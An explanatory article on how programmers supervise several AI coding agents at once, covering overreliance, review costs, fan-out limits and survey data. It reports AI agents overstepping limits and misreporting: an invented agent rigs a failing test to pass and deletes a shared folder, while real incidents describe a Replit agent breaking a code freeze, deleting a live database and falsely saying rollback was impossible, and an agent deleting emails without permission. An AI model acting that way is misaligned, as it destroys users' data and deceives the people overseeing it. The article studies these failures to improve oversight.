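# Delegating too much to AI agents: overreliance, lost oversight and the strain reported by heavy users

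## How people run several AI agents at once

An AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that plans and takes actions to reach a goal its user sets, using tools such as computer commands, files and the web. Agents spread quickly among programmers in 2025 and 2026, and some programmers now run several at once. Some of them report that they lose track of what their agents are doing, approve actions without reading them, accept work they do not understand, and end the day exhausted or unable to stop. Knowing what an agent does and how much of it the user sees helps to tell these complaints apart.

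### The agent loop

A chatbot replies to a message with text. If the text contains a command, the user decides whether to copy and run it. An agent runs the command for the user, reads the result and continues from there.

When a user types "show the prices on the website in euros", the agent program sends this text to the language model with a list of available tools. The model replies with a rough plan and a request for one tool, such as a search of the files for the word "price". The program runs the search and adds the result to the conversation, which the model uses to produce its next reply. Over the next few rounds, the agent might open a file, change some lines, start the website, read an error message and change the lines again. This cycle of planning, acting and reading the result is called the agent loop. It ends when the model replies without requesting a tool, the program hits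 a limit on time or cost, or the user stops it.

A session is one running instance of an agent, with its own task and its own memory of the conversation. That memory has a fixed size, and Osmani (2026) warns in *The Code Agent Orchestra*, a talk for programmers, that important details drop out as the conversation grows. Sessions do not share memories by default, so a correction typed into one does not reach the others.

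### What the user gets to see

Most agent products pause at certain points to show an approval prompt, which asks the user's permission for an action such as running a command or installing software. The session stops until the user answers. Users who find this tedious can turn on auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking, either for everything or only for harmless-looking actions such as reading files.

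The user receives the finished work as a diff, which shows the lines added to and removed from existing files. In a team, the programmer then usually opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the shared version of the software. Colleagues can examine the proposal and reject it. Tests do part of the checking. They are small programs that run a piece of the software and compare the outcome with the expected one, and an agent can run them inside its loop. Osmani describes setups in which the tests start automatically whenever an agent marks a task as done, and the agent has to keep working until they pass. He also warns that agents can write valid tests that miss the cases that matter.

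Some users require agents to submit a written plan for review before writing any code, since a bad plan is easier to fix than bad code.

An agent can also start other agents, called subagents, to do parts of its task. In Osmani's example, the user asks for a small bookmarks website, and the main agent splits the job among three subagents. One builds the database, another writes the rules for valid input, and a third waits for reports from both before building the part that answers requests from browsers. The user types one instruction and talks only to the main agent. For bigger jobs, Osmani also recommends having subagents start subagents of their own. The details of that work never reach the main agent, and the user is unlikely to see them either.

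### From one session to several

Parallel sessions are a different arrangement, in which one person runs several sessions at once on different tasks and responds to each directly. People do this mostly to use the time they would otherwise spend waiting. Osmani mentions gaps of two to five minutes in which an agent works and its user has nothing to do. Each session usually gets its own working copy of the files so that the agents do not overwrite each other's changes.

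The practice had doubters from the start, including some who took it up. In *New trend*, published in the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, Gergely quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who at first saw little point in it because somebody has to review what agents write and he could barely keep up with one. He changed his mind for research, maintenance and other jobs that need little thought, but still reviewed only one significant change at a time. Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, had cut back because "it's only so much my mind can review!" Gergely suspected that senior engineers would adapt best, since many of them already review colleagues' work across two to five projects and cope with constant interruption. At the time, they were the only people he had heard of using parallel agents successfully.

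Some sessions run unattended for much longer than a few minutes. Osmani describes a loop where an agent does one small task from a list, runs the tests, saves the change if they pass, and starts the next task with its memory cleared. He suggests beginning with one such loop overnight. He also lists cloud services that keep working after the user closes the laptop and return a pull request.

### Half an hour with three sessions

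The following half hour is invented, but its events are ordinary. Ruth maintains the website of an online shop. At nine o'clock she starts three agent sessions. The refund session is for adding a way for customers to cancel an order and get their money back. The checkout session is for finding out why a test of the payment page fails about one time in five, and fixing it. The invoice session is for replacing an outdated component that produces PDF invoices. Ruth has auto-approve on for reading files, editing files in each session's working copy and running tests. The agents must ask her before doing anything else.

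| Time | Session | What happens | What Ruth reads | What goes unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:04 | Refund | The agent presents a plan in nine steps and waits | The whole plan | Nothing |
| 9:07 | Invoice | The agent asks to download the new component | The whole prompt | Nothing |
| 9:10 | Refund | The agent asks whether refunds include the delivery charge | The question; she starts typing an answer | The code so far |
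| 9:11 | Invoice | The agent asks to run a long command that deletes temporary files and, at its far end, a shared folder of sample invoices | The first few words; she approves | The rest of the command |
| 9:15 | Invoice | The agent stops to ask which date format to use | Nothing; she is in another window | The question, for eleven minutes |
| 9:17 | Checkout | The agent announces that the fault is gone and all tests pass | The summary and the green marks; she opens a pull request | The diff, six lines long |
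| 9:21 | Refund | The agent finishes, with 640 changed lines in 14 files | The two files that handle payments; she opens a pull request | The other twelve files |
| 9:26 | Invoice | The session is still waiting | The earlier conversation, to recall the task; she answers | Any record of what the 9:11 command deleted |

By half past nine, Ruth has two pull requests open and one session running. Three things have gone wrong without her noticing, although the morning looks productive.

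### Where oversight fails: goal, action, result, person

Ruth wanted customers to be able to cancel only orders the shop had not yet shipped. Her instruction left out that limit, the plan repeated her wording, and the agent built a button that also refunds orders already delivered. Oversight failed when the goal was set. The code does what she typed, and the agent's tests follow the same reading, so a reviewer who compares the code with the instruction will find no mismatch.

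In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents why they intervene. The most common reason, chosen by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction. 54% chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% chose changes beyond what they had asked for. The researchers recruited participants in August and September 2026 through social media, referrals and a platform for paid survey participants, and excluded incomplete, duplicate, hurried and suspicious responses from the 583 submissions. The sample does not represent developers at large, and the answers describe what people think they do.

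The deletion at 9:11 is a failure at the action. The project's version history didn't include the sample invoices, so no diff will show that they are gone, and even a perfect code review would miss the deletion. Among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 34% gave a risky or destructive command as a reason for stepping in, about half as many as gave a misunderstood task. Such commands may be rare, or people may often fail to notice them; the survey results don't show which. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because only 20% said they log or audit their agents' actions.

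The checkout session failed at the result. The agent had changed the test so that it runs up to three times and counts as passed if any attempt succeeds. The marks turned green, but the fault in the payment page is still there. Ruth would have seen this if she had read six lines of the diff. In the survey, 41% said agents often claim to have finished when parts are missing or broken, and 39% said they often get plausible but incorrect output. Reading more carefully only partly helps, because 51% found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code and 55% had difficulty with large changes or changes across several files.

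Ruth approved the deletion because she was in the middle of answering another session, and the invoice session sat idle for eleven minutes because she was looking elsewhere. All the information she needed was on one of her screens, but she didn't have enough attention to follow every session, and she will have less at five in the afternoon. Among the surveyed developers, 58% rated keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents as very or extremely mentally demanding. Yet 83% said that agents had reduced their workload, and half of the sample reported both a lighter workload and high demands from at least five of ten supervision activities. Both can be true because an agent can take over the typing and leave its user with the more tiring part of the job.

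Failures at the four places make one another more likely. Ruth would probably have opened the six-line diff if the half hour had been quieter. But a remedy for one place may do nothing for the next. A rule that blocks deletions would have saved the sample invoices and would not have changed the refund button.

### How common agent use is

Agent use is now common among programmers, though survey estimates vary. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 31% of respondents used agents at work. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that the share was 59% in a late April 2026 survey of about 1,100 people, and that daily use had risen from 14% to 37%. The share who use no AI tools also rose, from 14% to 21%, which would be odd for the same population a year later, so the two samples may differ in more than date.

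JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% of professional developers used coding agents at work at least weekly in May–July 2026, and 68% used them daily. The comparable weekly figure from Stack Overflow's April survey is 50%. Part of the gap must come from who answered. JetBrains counted only people who program in a technical job, over 15,000 of them, while Stack Overflow's respondents included students, academic researchers and executives. JetBrains also set quotas by region and reweighted its sample, partly to adjust for familiarity with its own products, so its figure is probably the better guide to working programmers. However, JetBrains has an interest in the result because it makes programming software and sells its own agents.

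The newest large survey, Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Libnanews, in *Developers*, reports that 65.9% of the 17,464 people who answered the question on usage ticked "coding assistants or agents". That option combines agents with tools that only suggest the next line, so the figure does not show how many people use agents. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) adds that Stack Overflow changed the wording of its AI question in 2026 and that its respondents choose to take part, which makes comparisons between years unreliable.

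For *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), JetBrains asked the 15,000 developers in its survey what share of their previous month's code came entirely from agents. The average was about 47%, according to the Japanese trade site ITmedia in *コードの8割をAIに任せる時代に突入？*. About 22% of developers let agents write more than four fifths of their code. This was more common among developers with six or more years of experience (25%) than among those with one or two (18%). Entrepreneur's *Here’s What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026) reports from the Stack Overflow data that 31% of daily AI users spend at least four hours a day with AI tools, including chatbots.

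Running several agents is less common than using one. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 69% of respondents had a single agent in their workflow, 17% had several specialised agents and 16% had several that overlapped or worked together. The question did not distinguish parallel sessions from subagents, so it is hard to tell from these shares how many people work the way Ruth does. Of the people with several agents, 77% to 85% worked with agents daily, compared with 54% of those with one.

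There is very little evidence on heavy use outside programming. The April survey asked about agents at work, "development or otherwise", and found that 50% of senior executives and 28% of academic researchers used them daily. By industry, daily use ranged from 55% in financial technology to 17% in energy, with healthcare at 36% and government at 35%. But the survey reached these people through a programmers' website, and a programmer employed by a hospital counts under healthcare. It also had only about 1,100 respondents across thirteen industries, an average of fewer than a hundred per industry. JetBrains and Wu and colleagues questioned only people who develop software. It is not known how many lawyers, analysts or administrators spend their day supervising several agents.

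## What counts as delegating too much

Ruth delegated a lot in half an hour, and most of it was sensible. Writing the 640 lines of refund code herself would have taken much longer, and she would have made mistakes too. A useful test of delegating too much has to flag the command and the six-line diff she should have read, but not the rest of the work she handed over.

Over-delegation means handing an agent work, checks or decisions when the expected loss from mistakes outweighs the time and effort of keeping them. Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so over-delegation depends on what the user could know at the time, not on the outcome. A user who lets an agent experiment on the only copy of a customer database has over-delegated even if nothing goes wrong, while one who loses ten minutes to a faulty script may still have judged well.

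### Doing, checking and deciding

A user can hand over three things: doing the work, checking it, and deciding what is wanted. When Ruth asked for a refund button, she meant to hand over only the work. She also handed over most of the checking, since she left twelve of the fourteen files to the agent's tests. Without noticing, she let the agent decide which orders customers could cancel.

Bad work is the easiest of these to fix, as long as somebody checks it. An agent that checks its own work can repeat the misunderstanding that caused the mistake. Handing over a decision by accident is the hardest to discover later, but often the easiest to prevent. Ruth could have kept hers by adding one sentence to her instruction.

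Answering an approval prompt is also a way of checking what an agent does. It may be the only check on actions that don't appear in a diff, such as the deletion of the sample invoices.

### Misuse, overreliance and related terms

Psychologists who studied pilots and plant operators named similar mistakes decades ago. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for neglecting it. They used "abuse" for when designers and managers automate a job without regard for how well people can do the part left to them. A present-day example would be an employer who gives each programmer five agents to supervise and no time to review their work.

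According to *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a rational person relies on an automated aid when doing so brings the larger gain or the smaller loss. Misuse is relying on the aid when it doesn't, and disuse is failing to rely on it when it does. Over-delegation extends this reasoning to AI agents. The aids in that research answered a question that somebody else had set, such as whether a photograph showed a soldier, while an agent also fills in whatever the question left open.

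Overreliance, in the narrower sense that suits agents, means accepting an AI system's output or action when it is wrong and a reasonable check would have shown the error. Ruth overrelied on the checkout agent when she accepted its green marks. Over-delegation doesn't require an actual error, only that handing over the task was a bad risk. Ruth could also overrely without over-delegating if she reviewed the diff herself but let a wrong line through because the agent's summary sounded convincing.

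Automation bias and complacency help explain why people rely too much on AI agents. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine fails to report. Ruth would show it if she believed the agent's statement that the fault was gone despite a new complaint in her inbox about a failed payment. Complacency is monitoring an automated system less closely than its error rate warrants, usually while busy with other tasks. Ruth was complacent when she approved the deletion command.

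In their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Anyone running parallel sessions works under similar conditions. Researchers don't agree on the boundary between complacency and automation bias. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link automation bias to wrong advice and complacency to missing advice. Under their distinction, relying on automation that fails to give a warning would count as complacency, but the wider definition of automation bias covers that case too.

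Trust and autonomy are not mistakes in themselves. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, speak of overtrust only when trust exceeds what the automation can do. They treat trust as an attitude, an expectation that the automation will help a person reach a goal in an uncertain situation where that person has something to lose. They treat reliance as a behaviour, and people can rely on things they do not trust. Ruth might think poorly of the invoice agent and still approve its command because she is in a hurry.

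*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines autonomy as the degree to which an agent can decide on and execute actions independently. An agent with permission to do anything to a throwaway copy of the shop's website has a lot of autonomy, but Ruth risks almost nothing by granting it.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose an agent has finished something and its user wonders whether to look at it. Let p be the chance of an error, d the chance that the check catches it, L the loss if it gets through, and c the cost of the check, which is mostly the user's time. A user who skips the check faces an expected loss of p × L. A user who checks pays c and still faces an expected loss of p × (1 − d) × L from errors the check misses. Checking therefore saves p × d × L in expected losses, and skipping the check is a mistake when

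p × d × L > c

The formula leaves out the work of repairing an error after catching it and the time spent on false alarms, so checking is a little less worthwhile than the formula implies.

An agent's script for renaming product photos might have a 2% chance of being wrong, and an error would cost $200 to clean up. Checking the script takes five minutes, which costs $5 at $60 an hour, and has a 70% chance of catching an error if there is one. The expected saving is 0.02 × 0.7 × $200 = $2.80, which is less than the $5 cost of the check, so the check isn't worth doing.

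Now take a command that alters the customer database. The agent gets such commands wrong only once in a thousand times, but an error would cost $100,000. The check again costs $5 and catches 70% of errors. The expected saving is 0.001 × 0.7 × $100,000 = $70, so Ruth should check.

The database command is twenty times less likely to contain an error than the photo script, but checking the command saves twenty-five times as much. A user who considers only how often the agent makes mistakes will read the script and approve the command without reading it.

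The value of d depends on both the check and the error. Reading diffs would have given Ruth a high d for the altered payment test and a d of zero for the deleted invoices. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to supervise agents while they run. Their position paper draws on earlier research, so it does not supply values for d. If d is close to zero, a careful review takes time without protecting anyone.

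The same comparison works for whole tasks, as long as it counts human mistakes too. Suppose an agent would get a job wrong 4% of the time and Ruth 3% of the time, and an error costs $1,000. Handing the job over adds $10 to the expected loss. If it also saves her two hours, worth $120, she should hand it over.

### Four objections to the criterion

Users rarely know *p*. Reid and colleagues note that language models often misstate their confidence, lose track of the task over long contexts and react to small changes in wording, and that scientists find these weaknesses hard to characterise. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002), a chapter on how operators choose between automatic and manual control, lists wrong estimates of each option's value among the causes of both misuse and disuse.

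A faultless record is limited evidence that an agent is reliable. By a common statistical rule of thumb, the highest plausible error rate after n faultless runs is about 3/n, so an agent with 100 faultless runs could still have an error rate of about 3%. This estimate applies only if the next task resembles the previous hundred.

A rough estimate of p is often enough. The check is worth its cost when the error rate is above c / (d × L), which is about 3.6% for the photo script. Ruth may not know whether the true rate is 2% or 5%, but a wrong guess costs her only about two dollars. For the database command, the threshold is about 1 in 14,000. She would need about 42,000 faultless runs before her own experience could justify skipping the check, so she should check no matter how well the agent has done so far.

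A harder problem is that part of L falls on colleagues, customers or the people who maintain the software later. Suppose an unread change has a 2% chance of causing $2,000 of damage, of which only $100 falls on the user. With d at 0.7, the check saves $28 on average, but only $1.40 of that goes to the user, who spends $5 on the check. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* reports that automation bias has harmed bystanders as well as users, in ways ranging from false legal accusations to death.

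L should include everyone's losses, but a hurried user has little reason to count them all. Mitchell and colleagues observe that the burden of oversight currently falls almost entirely on users. The person who has to do the check may therefore gain little from it. The criterion still shows which checks people ought to make, but it poorly predicts which ones they will make.

Average savings are a poor guide when a single loss would be ruinous and irreversible. Suppose a command has a 1 in 20,000 chance of destroying all of a small firm's records, which would cost the firm $100,000 and close it. With d at 0.7, a check saves $3.50 on average and costs $5. The owner may still reasonably check, just as people pay more for fire insurance than their expected loss from fire. For ruinous losses, the criterion sets only a minimum amount of checking.

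The check also has to come before the action if the damage is permanent, unless the damage can be made reversible. If a tested backup reduces the loss from a bad database command from $100,000 to $500, the expected saving from reading the command drops from $70 to 35 cents, and Ruth can skip that check. This works only if the agent can't access the backup.

Finally, c rises with every added session, because Ruth has to recall what each agent was doing and leave another one waiting. Suppose she makes forty checks a day that save $8 each and cost $5 each, for a total gain of $120. She then opens another session, which raises the cost of each check to $9, so none of the forty is worth making. By the criterion, she is right to skip them all, but she is $120 worse off. Her mistake, if there was one, was opening the session. It has to earn enough to cover both its own costs and the lost $120, so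 she needs to apply the comparison to the number of sessions as well as to each check.

### Delegating too little

Checking the photo script costs $2.20 more than it is expected to save, so fifty such checks a day waste $110. Delegating too little is as much an error as delegating too much, because money lost to needless caution is worth the same as money lost to carelessness.

Overreliance on automated advice is also well documented. Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments in which students viewed about 200 slides of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. In one experiment, students saw a computer aid's answer before giving their own. The aid was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Students erred 27% of the time when the aid was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right, so they were more likely to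 follow bad advice than to reject good advice.

In related studies, the students saw the aid's answer only after committing to their own. They then chose whether a reward in cafeteria coupons would depend on their answers or the aid's. Among those who had learned that the aid was far better than they were, 81% still chose their own answers. In one experiment, nearly a quarter of participants explained such a choice by saying they trusted the aid less than themselves.

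Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the reversal to when the students saw the aid's answer. That is plausible but not certain, because following advice on a single slide is a different decision from betting on an overall record. If they are right, users of coding agents are likely to rely on them too much, since they usually see the finished work before forming their own view. But judging photographs for cafeteria coupons is very different from reviewing software.

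People also delegate too little at work. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost some of the benefit of automation. Anthropic, which sells agents, claims that users give them less autonomy than the models can handle. Needless checks rarely make the news, so public accounts of agent use probably exaggerate the share of mistakes that come from delegating too much.

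### Three incidents

Accident reports, such as the 290 collected about agents damaging files, show what users delegated and whether a worthwhile check was available. They can't be used to estimate how often agents cause damage, because nobody reports all the sessions that end well.

Blame can fall on more than one party. The user is at fault if they skipped an available check that was worth the effort. The product is at fault if a modest design change would have prevented the damage whatever the user did. The model is at fault if it acted against a clear instruction or misreported what it had done.

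#### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a programming platform company. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported from his posts. The deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change. Lemkin had delegated the programming but tried to keep control over when changes could be made, apparently with only an instruction to enforce the freeze.

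He had seen warning signs. Tom's Hardware reports that he had already complained of "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data". Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reproduces a post in which he wrote that Replit was "constantly ignoring code freezes". Giving the agent access to live data was over-delegation, even though he had told it to change nothing, because the chance of error was so high and there was so much to lose.

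After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data with a rollback, a return to an earlier saved version. He believed this at first, then recovered the data himself. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that included database changes, although the passage referred to the development environment and may have left him unsure whether a rollback would work on live data. Trying one would have taken little effort, so his initial belief is a clear case of overreliance. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim.

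The product was most at fault. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible", and the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones. That separation would have protected Lemkin however badly he or the model behaved. The model was also at fault, because it violated the freeze and gave false information about the rollback. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it generated an explanation that it had panicked. This is weak evidence of the cause because, as Mitchell and colleagues warn, agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour.

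#### An inbox, February 2026

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her main inbox. She asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails. LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* describes hundreds of emails, some of which the agent archived, although its headline refers to the entire inbox.

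Yue delegated the sorting but explicitly kept the decision for herself. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent had gained her trust by working well for weeks on a test inbox. She could infer little from that record about p on her real inbox, which was larger. LatestLY places the failure during "compaction", when an agent program shortens a conversation that has grown too long for its memory. Her instruction to wait may have been lost then, though the reports do not establish this.

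She noticed the deletions as they happened, but could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on. Watching the agent protected her much less than she might have expected. The d in the criterion is therefore the chance of catching an error in time to prevent the loss.

The product appears to be mostly at fault, because an instruction to ask first should survive a long conversation and a stop command should work wherever the user gives it. The model may also be at fault if it still had the instruction when it began deleting. Yue was less at fault, though she could, with little effort, have given the agent permission to read emails but not to delete them.

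#### A course database, early 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move another of his websites to Amazon's cloud. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent advised against putting both sites on the same infrastructure, but Grigorev did not think separate setups were worth the cost and trouble.

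The agent used Terraform, a program that can create or destroy entire systems of servers and databases. Fortune (2026) reports that a setup mistake on Grigorev's new laptop led the software to treat the live system as safe to delete. A command meant to clean up duplicates erased the courses' live database and its backup snapshots.

Grigorev delegated both the work and the check on it to the agent. Terraform normally lists the changes it would make, then carries them out after a further command. Readers in dsr12's discussion thread *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (2026) quote him as writing that he let the agent run both steps "instead of going through the plan manually". He could have read the list before letting the agent continue and confirmed that the new laptop had the correct record of what was live. These checks would probably have taken minutes, and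 years of course data were at stake. His backups also gave him less protection than a user would expect, because the same command could delete the snapshots.

The user, Grigorev, bears most of the fault here. He rejected the agent's sound warning about the shared setup, then left it to make a check he was well qualified to make himself. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* notes that he knows Terraform well enough to teach it. The model still ran a destructive command without establishing what it would destroy, and a block on deleting live databases would have limited the damage.

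The eventual loss was smaller than some reports suggest. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a public incident monitor, describes the data as lost, but Grigorev's account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, explains how the database was restored.

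## How many agents one person can supervise

Each extra session makes Ruth's checks take more effort, so at some point another agent does her more harm than good. Robotics researchers studied a similar limit more than twenty years ago, when they wanted one operator to control several robots or drones. They used the term fan-out for the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once. For AI agents, fan-out is the number one person can keep usefully at work.

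### The fan-out formula

Neglect time (NT) is how long an agent works usefully without anyone attending to it. Interaction time (IT) is how long the user then needs to get it working well again, including time to read its output, decide what to do and type an instruction.

Suppose each of Ruth's agents works for 12 minutes before it needs her, and each intervention takes her 4 minutes. While one agent works, she has time for three interventions with other agents. Counting the first agent, she can run four:

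fan-out = NT / IT + 1 = 12 / 4 + 1 = 4

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive the formula from the share of an operator's time that one robot takes up. Each of Ruth's agents needs her for 4 minutes of its 16-minute cycle, or a quarter of her time, so four agents take up all of it. They write "interaction effort" instead of "interaction time" because most of the effort is thinking, which Olsen and Goodrich had no way to time.

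Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, use the version with times and treat the result as an upper bound. This bound applies to identical robots that work independently. In a mixed team, each robot's neglect time has to be long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. If Ruth needs 15 minutes to review the refund code, she can't also run an agent that goes wrong after 10 minutes unattended, even if her average times suggest she can.

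Neglect time ends when the work drops below the standard the user will accept, so people can often raise their fan-out by accepting worse work. Neglect time can also run out while the agent is still working. Ruth's refund agent kept working until 9:21, but it had been building the wrong button from the start.

Olsen and Wood ran into this problem in *Fan-out* when they measured how long simulated robots kept going before they got stuck. The measurements were too high because real users stepped in earlier, when they saw a robot heading for a dead end or didn't trust it. They switched to activity time, which is how long a robot makes progress after a command, and divided that by interaction time without adding one. The two formulas agree if a robot keeps moving while its operator attends to it. If it stops, as a coding agent usually does, their formula gives only the number of agents at work.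 For Ruth it would give three, although she would have four sessions open, because one would always be waiting for her to finish with it.

### Experiments with robots and drones

Olsen and Wood had groups of eight people race to find ten targets in simulated mazes, with 18 robots each. They offered prize money for the fastest because some earlier volunteers, who got paid regardless of how they did, had barely tried. They measured fan-out as the average number of robots making progress.

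| Robot | What it does at an obstacle | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Stops | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounce | Bounces off and keeps trying to get closer to its goal | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plan | Works out a way around obstacles within range of its sensors | 5.11 | 9.09 |

With the same controls, people kept from one to nine robots going, depending on the robot and the maze. A claim that people can handle a certain number of AI agents therefore means little without details of the agents and the work.

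The formula predicts that identical controls should demand the same effort per robot, and they roughly did in these two races. The prediction held less well when the researchers varied the robots' speed. Slowing the bounce robots to a fifth of their top speed raised fan-out from 1.62 to 4.44, so a high fan-out doesn't always mean more work gets done. The slower speed also raised the calculated effort per robot from 2.53 to 3.51, which Olsen and Wood attribute to monitoring more robots and switching between them. If the same is true of AI agents, Ruth would underestimate her interaction time by measuring it with only one session open.

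Crandall and colleagues tested whether measurements of individual robots could predict how well a team would do. They took the measurements with 13 people, then had another 24 people run three robots at once. In simple mazes, the predicted completion times were close to the actual ones. In complex mazes, teams made up mostly of the less independent robots finished much faster than predicted, because their operators had posted robots in different areas and ignored the ones with nothing to do nearby. This worked because any robot could collect any target. Ruth's sessions have different tasks, so when she neglects the invoice agent, the checkout agent can't do its work.

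Robots also lose time while they wait for their operator. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add this waiting time (WT) to the formula:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

In one experiment, 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones followed planned routes, and the operators had to change the plans when targets or threats changed. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds because the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds because the operator hadn't noticed that they needed attention. In the busier missions, these unnoticed delays made up 72% of all waiting time.

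Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the software the operators used. Even with the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds, the prediction fell by 36%. Another version recommended schedule changes, which so absorbed operators that they missed drones in trouble. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, though the direction of the effect is more convincing.

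### The formula applied to coding agents

Suppose Ruth takes another 3 minutes to notice each request and recall the task. Her fan-out drops from 4 to about 2.7 (12 / (4 + 3) + 1), so she can keep up with two sessions but not quite three.

This may be slightly too pessimistic, because the formula treats all waiting as if it used up Ruth's attention. If the invoice session waits while she reviews the refund code, only the agent loses time. Recalling a task does use up her attention. Unnoticed requests also used up the operator's attention in the drone experiment, since Cummings and Mitchell counted those waits only when the operator was doing nothing else. A paused coding agent is also safer than an unattended drone, which can fly into enemy fire.

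But a user who runs as many agents as the formula allows has no time to spare. Cummings and Mitchell mention earlier studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Even without the extra 3 minutes, four sessions would take up all of Ruth's time, three 75% and two 50%, so by that standard she should run two.

Giving agents longer tasks increases the number one person can supervise, called fan-out, only if review time grows proportionally less than the agents' working time. If an agent works for 60 minutes and leaves 30 minutes of review, fan-out is 60 / 30 + 1 = 3. An eight-hour run that needs four hours of review also gives a fan-out of 3.

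Longer runs slightly reduce the share of time a supervisor loses to switching between tasks. If recalling a task always takes 3 minutes, 12 minutes of agent work and 6 of review give a fan-out (the number of agents one person can supervise) of 2.3, while 60 minutes of work and 30 of review give 2.8. With this ratio of work to review, fan-out stays below 3 however long the runs are.

Interaction time also includes preparation. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that can run alone for a long time if its operator writes the instructions in formal logic. Writing them could take so much effort that the operator ends up with less free time than before. A very detailed brief for a coding agent could have the same drawback, although it may save at least as much time as it takes to write by reducing questions and corrections.

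Programmers' own estimates are close to these figures. In *Your parallel Agent limit*, Osmani (2026) puts his ceiling at three to four sessions, depending on how complex they are. When he runs three sessions for two hours, he sizes each task so that he can review its output in 30 minutes. If the agents worked alone for the full two hours, the formula would give 120 / 30 + 1 = 5. His lower ceiling is plausible because he also describes constant interruptions to decide whether an agent is on the right track.

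Osmani offers no measurements, and his limit may not suit other people. He thinks the scope of each task matters more than the number of agents, and expects two agents on new design problems to be more exhausting than four on well-defined migrations. He says he gets more usable code from three sessions he reviews well than from six he half-supervises. He recommends that users treat a drop in their confidence in the work they accept as a sign that they have reached their limit.

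### Sixty-four agents and one engineer

A project from May 2026 makes these limits seem far too low. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript code outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory mistakes that had been making Bun crash. The original had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments, and the translation took 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that translating it by hand would have taken three experienced engineers about a year.

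He used about 50 workflows, scripts that run agents in a loop. In a typical one, an agent did a piece of work, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 agents each.

For 64 separate sessions, the formula requires a neglect time 63 times as long as the interaction time. If each intervention took 4 minutes, every agent would have to work usefully on its own for more than four hours. One person also could not have read the million lines the agents added in the 11 days. Even at one line per second without sleep, reading them would take about 280 hours, and 11 days have only 264.

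Sumner avoided the limit by supervising workflows instead of individual agents. He ran four workflows at a time, an ordinary number to supervise, and all four were part of the same project. He first spent about three hours working out rules for the translation with Claude, Anthropic's model, then tested the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. For most of the 11 days, he monitored the workflows and read their output. When he found a fault, he had Claude change the instructions that caused it and left the agents to correct the code.

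The agents needed this supervision about two minutes into the full run, when several were undoing one another's work because they shared one copy of the files. Sumner had the workflow's instructions changed to ban the commands responsible.

Sumner has a conflict of interest. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used one of its unreleased models. Others can confirm some of what he reports. Willison (2026) searched the installed copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun, and found the names of 563 Rust files. This shows that the translation is in use, though not how well it works.

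### What replaced reading the code

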